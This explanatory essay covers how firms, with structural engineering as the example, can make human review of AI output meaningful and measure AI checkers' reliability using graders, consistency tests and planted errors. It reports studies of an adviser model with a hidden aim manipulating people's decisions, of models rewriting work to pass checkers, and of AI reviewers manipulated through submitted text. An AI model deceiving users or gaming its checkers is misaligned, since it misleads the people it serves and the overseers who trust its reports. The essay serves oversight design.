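Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test understanding directly. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worries about a flood of papers and about speakers who can't answer basic questions.

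For the 2027 STOC conference, authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

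The committee calls these rules experiments, and it is too early to judge them. They did not keep submissions down. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences, and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. A good talk doesn't prove that a theorem is right, and an author can rehearse a recording. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. The idea would still transfer well to engineering, where an engineer could explain to a colleague before signing how the loads reach the ground and which assumption would do the most damage if wrong.

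### What makes human review work better

Good experimental evidence supports having people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) both cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It also took more effort, which is a drawback for a firm that adopted AI to save time.

**Doing a rough calculation first** applies the same idea to engineering, but the evidence for it comes from those experiments on other decisions, not from tests with structural engineers. For the 8 m beam, an engineer who had estimated the moment for simple supports would want to know why Model B's answer was a third lower. A rough estimate won't reveal a 5% error or a mistaken assumption that the engineer shares with the model.

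**Giving the reviewer evidence as well as a verdict** has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. *Trusting the Tool* cites work showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task. As with critiques, evidence is most useful when the engineer can look it up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested offering alternatives, by showing people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be chance.

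**Reviewing a sample in depth** means also examining work the AI has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases flagged by AI, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met an error target, depending on how many detectable errors the AI flagged. When people also gave other cases an ordinary review, 25 to 27 did. The simulation used assumed success rates and did not test real reviewers. Sampling also leaves most calculations unread, so it is better suited to finding recurring faults than to approving one critical beam.

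**A private warning from a second AI** can help when the first one is trying to mislead. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire, with advice from a model that sometimes had a hidden aim. When it did, it steered people to the choice that served that aim 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% if a weaker model watched the conversation and warned them. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision when the adviser was honest. These results don't show whether warnings would help as much against honest mistakes.

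### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in critical infrastructure, employment and credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

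These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and awareness may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the errors from affecting the physicians' reasoning. The rule for biometric identification is stricter because it requires two people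 to verify the match separately.

### Information or a signature

A human check of work the AI has already accepted adds information only if the reviewer is more likely to reject wrong items than right ones. Suppose 2% of the accepted items are wrong. If a reviewer approves 99% of the right items and 95% of the wrong ones, 1.9% of the approved items will still be wrong. If a second reviewer approves the same share of right items but only 30% of the wrong ones, that figure falls to 0.6%. Both reviewers approve nearly everything, so a firm can't tell them apart by counting approvals.

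The second kind of reviewer usually has something the AI lacked, such as knowledge of the site or a separate calculation. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* offers some support for this. It describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either alone because they made different errors. A person who reads the AI's answer first and finds it plausible, or who has no time to investigate a doubt, contributes much less of that difference.

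Such a signature still makes someone accountable, which may matter to a client or a licensing board, but it shouldn't count as a second check. For the 8 m beam, the firm's checking procedure must require the engineer to check the connection drawing, because rereading the arithmetic would add nothing.

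## How to tell whether an AI checker is reliable

If engineers won't reread everything a model accepts, someone has to decide what it may accept without human review. Published detection rates range from nearly perfect to very poor, so a firm has to measure its own checker on its own kind of work rather than rely on someone else's test.

### Who grades the checker?

Measuring how often a checker is wrong requires knowing the correct answers. If another model supplies those answers, someone has to measure how often that model is wrong, which again requires knowing the correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that such "infinite monitoring chains" are inevitable when people don't know the correct answers and don't want to take the experts on trust.

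Such a chain is easy to start by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compares an AI judge's verdicts on code quality with reference scores for 54 folders of code. Human experts scored only 15 of the folders, and a model calibrated on their scores scored the other 39. Most of the reported agreement was therefore between one model and another, which the paper calls "a real weakness".

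The chain ends only when the answer comes from outside the models, whether from an engineer, an external verifier or a record of planted errors. An engineer's answers are expensive, so it helps to know how many a model could replace.

### How much grading a model can take over

Suppose a firm wants to know how often its checker's verdicts are right. Engineers grade 200 verdicts, and another model, the grader, grades the same 200 and 10,000 more. The grader marks 80% of each set as right, but the engineers mark 90% of the shared 200 as right. The grader is about 10 points too harsh, so the firm corrects its estimate from 80% to 90%.

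Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The 10,000 extra grades make the 80% very precise, but the 10-point correction still depends on 200 cases, so more grades from the model would not make it any more precise.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) derives a limit on how many true grades any method of this kind can save. It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people grade a random sample, and that the corrected estimate is right on average. If *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true ones, each true grade used with the grader is worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) true grades used without it.

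They proved that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. The grader can therefore at most halve the number of correct answers people have to supply. The firm's 200 engineer-graded verdicts would be worth no more than 400 such verdicts, however many the grader marked.

For example, suppose the checker and the grader each reach the wrong verdict on 100 of 1,000 calculations. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 200 calculations, and the checker is wrong on 100 of those and the grader on the other 100. By the formula, each of the engineers' grades is then worth about 1.8 grades without the grader. If the two models share half of their mistakes, they disagree on only 100 calculations, and the grader marks 50 of the checker's mistakes as right. Each of the engineers' grades is then worth about 1.25.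 If the models share all their mistakes, they never disagree and the grader adds nothing.

A much better grader could save more. If it made a tenth as many mistakes as the checker, the limit would rise from 2 to 20. The limit also doesn't hold where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. But a firm will probably use the best model it can get as its checker, and then it won't have a much better grader.

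Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on general-knowledge questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. When graders marked answers right or wrong, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models graded a far weaker one, and was often well below 2. Those models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models a firm uses. It also applies to human graders who are less accurate than the model they grade.

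A grader that usually agrees with people still needs correcting. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that, for many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo suggests using a grader only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, and regards one below 0.2 as too poor to use. In the example above, the grader that shares none of the checker's mistakes scores 0.44, and the one that shares half of them scores just under 0.2.

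### What disagreement can prove

Some errors can be proved even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a firm requires two checkers to each get at least 95 of 100 calculations right, and they disagree on 12. Each disagreement involves at least one mistake, so one of the checkers must have made six or more and failed the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel turns this reasoning into an alarm that goes off only when a checker has failed.

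An alarm triggered by disagreement between two checkers can't identify which one failed, and it doesn't go off if both make the same mistakes. As *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) explains, consistency can only put an upper limit on accuracy. Two checkers that always agree could both be right every time or wrong every time.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

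Gorbett and colleagues developed a test that exposes some of the errors that two checkers share. They ask each checker separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so if both checkers accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs of claims on which this happens is called the "consistency floor", because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

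In their example, two checkers judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false claim that contradicts it, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. In the other 4, they reject the true claim, so their answers are wrong but consistent. The visible contradictions therefore put a floor of 6% on the rate of false agreement, which is actually 10%.

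The 8 m beam shows why the other four stay hidden. Suppose both checkers accept "the ends of this beam cannot rotate" and reject "the ends of this beam can rotate". They are both right if the ends are fixed, and they share an error if the ends are free to rotate. Their verdicts are the same either way, so analysing the verdicts cannot show which case is true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without correct answers or further assumptions, nobody can guarantee a higher minimum than the floor.

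In the experiments with models' written answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. With this tendency removed, the range was 30% to 78%. A high floor is a good reason to reject a pair of checkers, but a low floor is weak evidence that they are reliable. More consistent checkers leave fewer contradictions to find, so a floor of zero could mean that the two share no errors or that they make the same errors consistently.

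The method also needs pairs of statements in which exactly one is true. "This beam is strong enough in bending" and "this beam is too weak in shear" can both be true, and two checkers that rightly accepted both would appear to share an error. "Fixed" and "free to rotate" can both be false, because a real connection may partly restrain the beam.

To look for the hidden errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the two models' internal activity. It takes the claims that both models accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

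The best version scored 0.82 on claims from the dataset it was trained on, but detectors scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on unseen datasets. On familiar data, 31% to 48% of the claims it ranked in the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly selected claims. Checking that tenth would be a good use of an engineer's time. On unseen data, though, one version did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 tests. To train such a detector, a firm would need correct answers for its own type of work and access to the models' internal activity, which commercial providers rarely give.

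### Planting known errors

A firm can get the correct answers for a test more cheaply by adding the errors itself. It takes calculations that engineers have already verified, introduces errors into some, and leaves the rest unchanged. It then counts how many of the errors the checker misses and how many of the unchanged calculations the checker wrongly flags.

Song's experiment is a useful model for record-keeping. For each planted error, Song recorded the location, the original and altered text, the type, the severity and the correct answer. A program then matched the reviewers' comments to the errors by line number and shared keywords. It counted every other comment as a false alarm, even if it identified a real mistake in the original. An engineering firm should have someone read the unmatched comments, since a few may be the most valuable finds of the test.

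Planting errors is more efficient than rechecking accepted work at random. In the earlier example of 1,000 calculations, the checker passed 765, of which 5 were wrong. An engineer who rechecked 60 of the 765 would have about two chances in three of finding no errors, and would learn little about what the checker misses. Each planted error, by contrast, tests whether the checker catches a known mistake.

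A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a checker is reliable. Suppose a checker finds all 60 planted errors. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the checker misses no more than about 5% of such errors, but can't rule out a miss rate of 4%. If the checker misses one of the 60, this upper limit rises to 7.7%.

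| Miss rate the firm wants to rule out | Planted errors the checker must find without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply only if the planted errors are a fair sample of the errors that matter. Sixty errors spread evenly over five types give only 12 of each, and a checker that finds all 12 of one type could still miss 22% of the errors of that type.

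An AI checker can be much better at finding some types of error than others. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers, but only 22% of the citation errors. It would score about 74% on a test with nine numerical errors for every citation error, but 51% on a test with equal numbers of each. A firm should therefore record a separate detection rate for each type of error, and plant more of the errors that could make a structure collapse.

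### Planted errors can be too easy

Mahmud's reviewers missed real bugs more often than planted ones, and the gap may be much wider elsewhere. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used models to plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences. Its AI reviewing system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, but a smaller share of the less central ones. When tested on papers that authors had withdrawn because of real errors, the system identified the exact error in 16% of them and a similar problem in 26%.

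The gap between the two results is too large to ignore, even though they are not directly comparable. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning, and some of the withdrawal notes were vague. A model also did the scoring, and in a check on the planted errors, it recognised only 86.8% of the cases in which the system had found the contradiction.

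A firm can make its test more realistic by adding mistakes from its own records, such as those that checking engineers or contractors found in past projects. For the 8 m beam, the test should include a calculation that is correct for fixed ends, with a drawing that shows a connection free to rotate. It should also include a calculation with no information about the supports, to see whether the checker requests it.

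If the firm uses an AI critic to advise a judge, it can test both on the same calculations. Elasky and colleagues propose checking beforehand that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. The firm could run the judge alone, the critic alone and the two together. It could also attach false objections to correct calculations and count how often the judge accepts the objections. Problem-solving scores can't replace these tests, because in Elasky and colleagues' experiments the judge's problem-solving ability did not predict where a critic would help.

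### Sending low-confidence cases to people

A checker doesn't have to be reliable on every case if it can pass on the doubtful ones. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) presents a method for identifying them. A model chooses the better of two texts and gives a measure of its confidence. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

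Jung and colleagues measure a model's confidence by having it imitate several people. They show it examples of one person's past choices, ask for a verdict, and repeat this with examples from others. Confidence is high when the verdicts agree. This method was a better guide than asking the model how confident it was, which produced serious overconfidence.

They set the thresholds using about 500 cases for which they already had people's choices. For a single model, they start with a very strict threshold and lower it in small steps. At each step, they calculate how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be, using the same kind of calculation as for the 60 planted errors. They stop before this figure exceeds the user's chosen limit.

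The user chooses a target rate of agreement, such as 85%, and a level of certainty, such as 90%. The guarantee is that, with at least 90% certainty, the system's verdicts will agree with the majority of people at least 85% of the time, counting only the cases on which it gives a verdict. The certainty is below 100% because the 500 cases are drawn at random and may happen to be unrepresentative. The guarantee also requires that later cases come from the same source as those 500.

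In a test on chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the new method met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials and gave a verdict on 63% of cases. On summaries, with a 90% target, it gave a verdict on 56%. A firm would have needed people to judge the remaining 37% of chatbot cases or 44% of summaries, though these were old models and better ones might cover more cases.

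The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness. If most engineers would make a particular mistake, a system that also made it would meet the target. To use the method for calculations, a firm would have to replace people's preferences with verified answers.

The firm would also have to choose the target carefully. If only 5% of calculations are wrong, a checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time and meets a 90% target without finding a single error. A more useful target would limit the share of wrong calculations that the checker confidently accepts. Setting that target requires a few hundred wrong calculations, which the firm would again have to produce by planting errors.

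How much work an AI checker can take on depends on whether it is right more often when it is more confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this may not hold in practice, and proposes training a separate estimator of confidence. The estimator met the chosen target more often across several datasets and judge models. Confidence is least helpful when the checker shares a mistaken assumption with the system it is checking. If both assume fixed ends, for example, the checker's confidence is unlikely to drop because of that assumption.

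### When a measured rate stops applying

A test measures a particular checker on a particular kind of work. Either can change without the firm noticing.

A new model version can raise or lower the checker's miss rate. Results can also shift unexpectedly, as Claude Opus 5's did between runs of Yang and Wang's tests. A firm should repeat its test whenever the provider announces a new version, and run a smaller test regularly to check for unannounced changes.

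A checker may also become less reliable when the model it checks is updated, because the new version may make different mistakes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small models to judge older, weaker models' answers to competition maths problems, then tested these judges on answers from newer, stronger models. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge model and training method. Retraining on the newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

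The result may be partly because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers also did worse on the older ones in all but one case, which suggests that unfamiliar answers are a problem in themselves. A firm that uses a general-purpose model as its checker hasn't trained it this way, but it may have adjusted the instructions and thresholds to suit an older model's mistakes.

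A checker's test results may not apply to a new type of structure. Nearly all of Singh and colleagues' judges did worse on new problems than on new answers to problems they had seen in training. Similarly, a checker that finds every planted error in simply supported beams may still miss a wrong buckling length in a frame, because the beam calculations in the test would not contain that error. The firm should treat the miss rate for frames as unknown until it has tested the checker on them.

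Some evidence suggests that a careful method can remain reliable when the answers it checks come from a different source. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. However, the task and the type of question stayed the same, so this was a smaller change than moving from beams to frames.

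**Work written to pass the checker** is the hardest case, because the checker's verdicts help to produce it. Suppose a checker has a 10% chance of missing a certain mistake, independently each time it checks. If a model rewrites the calculation after each rejection but keeps the mistake, the checker will accept one of the first five versions 41% of the time. A test that shows the checker each calculation only once would still measure a miss rate of 10%.

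Training against the checker makes this worse, as the experiments on judge hacking showed. A person or model can also write text to influence the verdict. Teo and colleagues found that AI reviewers could still be manipulated through the papers they were reviewing. A firm should therefore limit resubmissions, count every attempt, and keep its test calculations from any person or model that produces the work.

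A firm can also plant errors in live projects, so that the test reflects the checker's current work. Someone outside the design team has to keep a list of the planted errors, confirm that each one is gone before the firm issues the calculation, and stop the test if any are unaccounted for.
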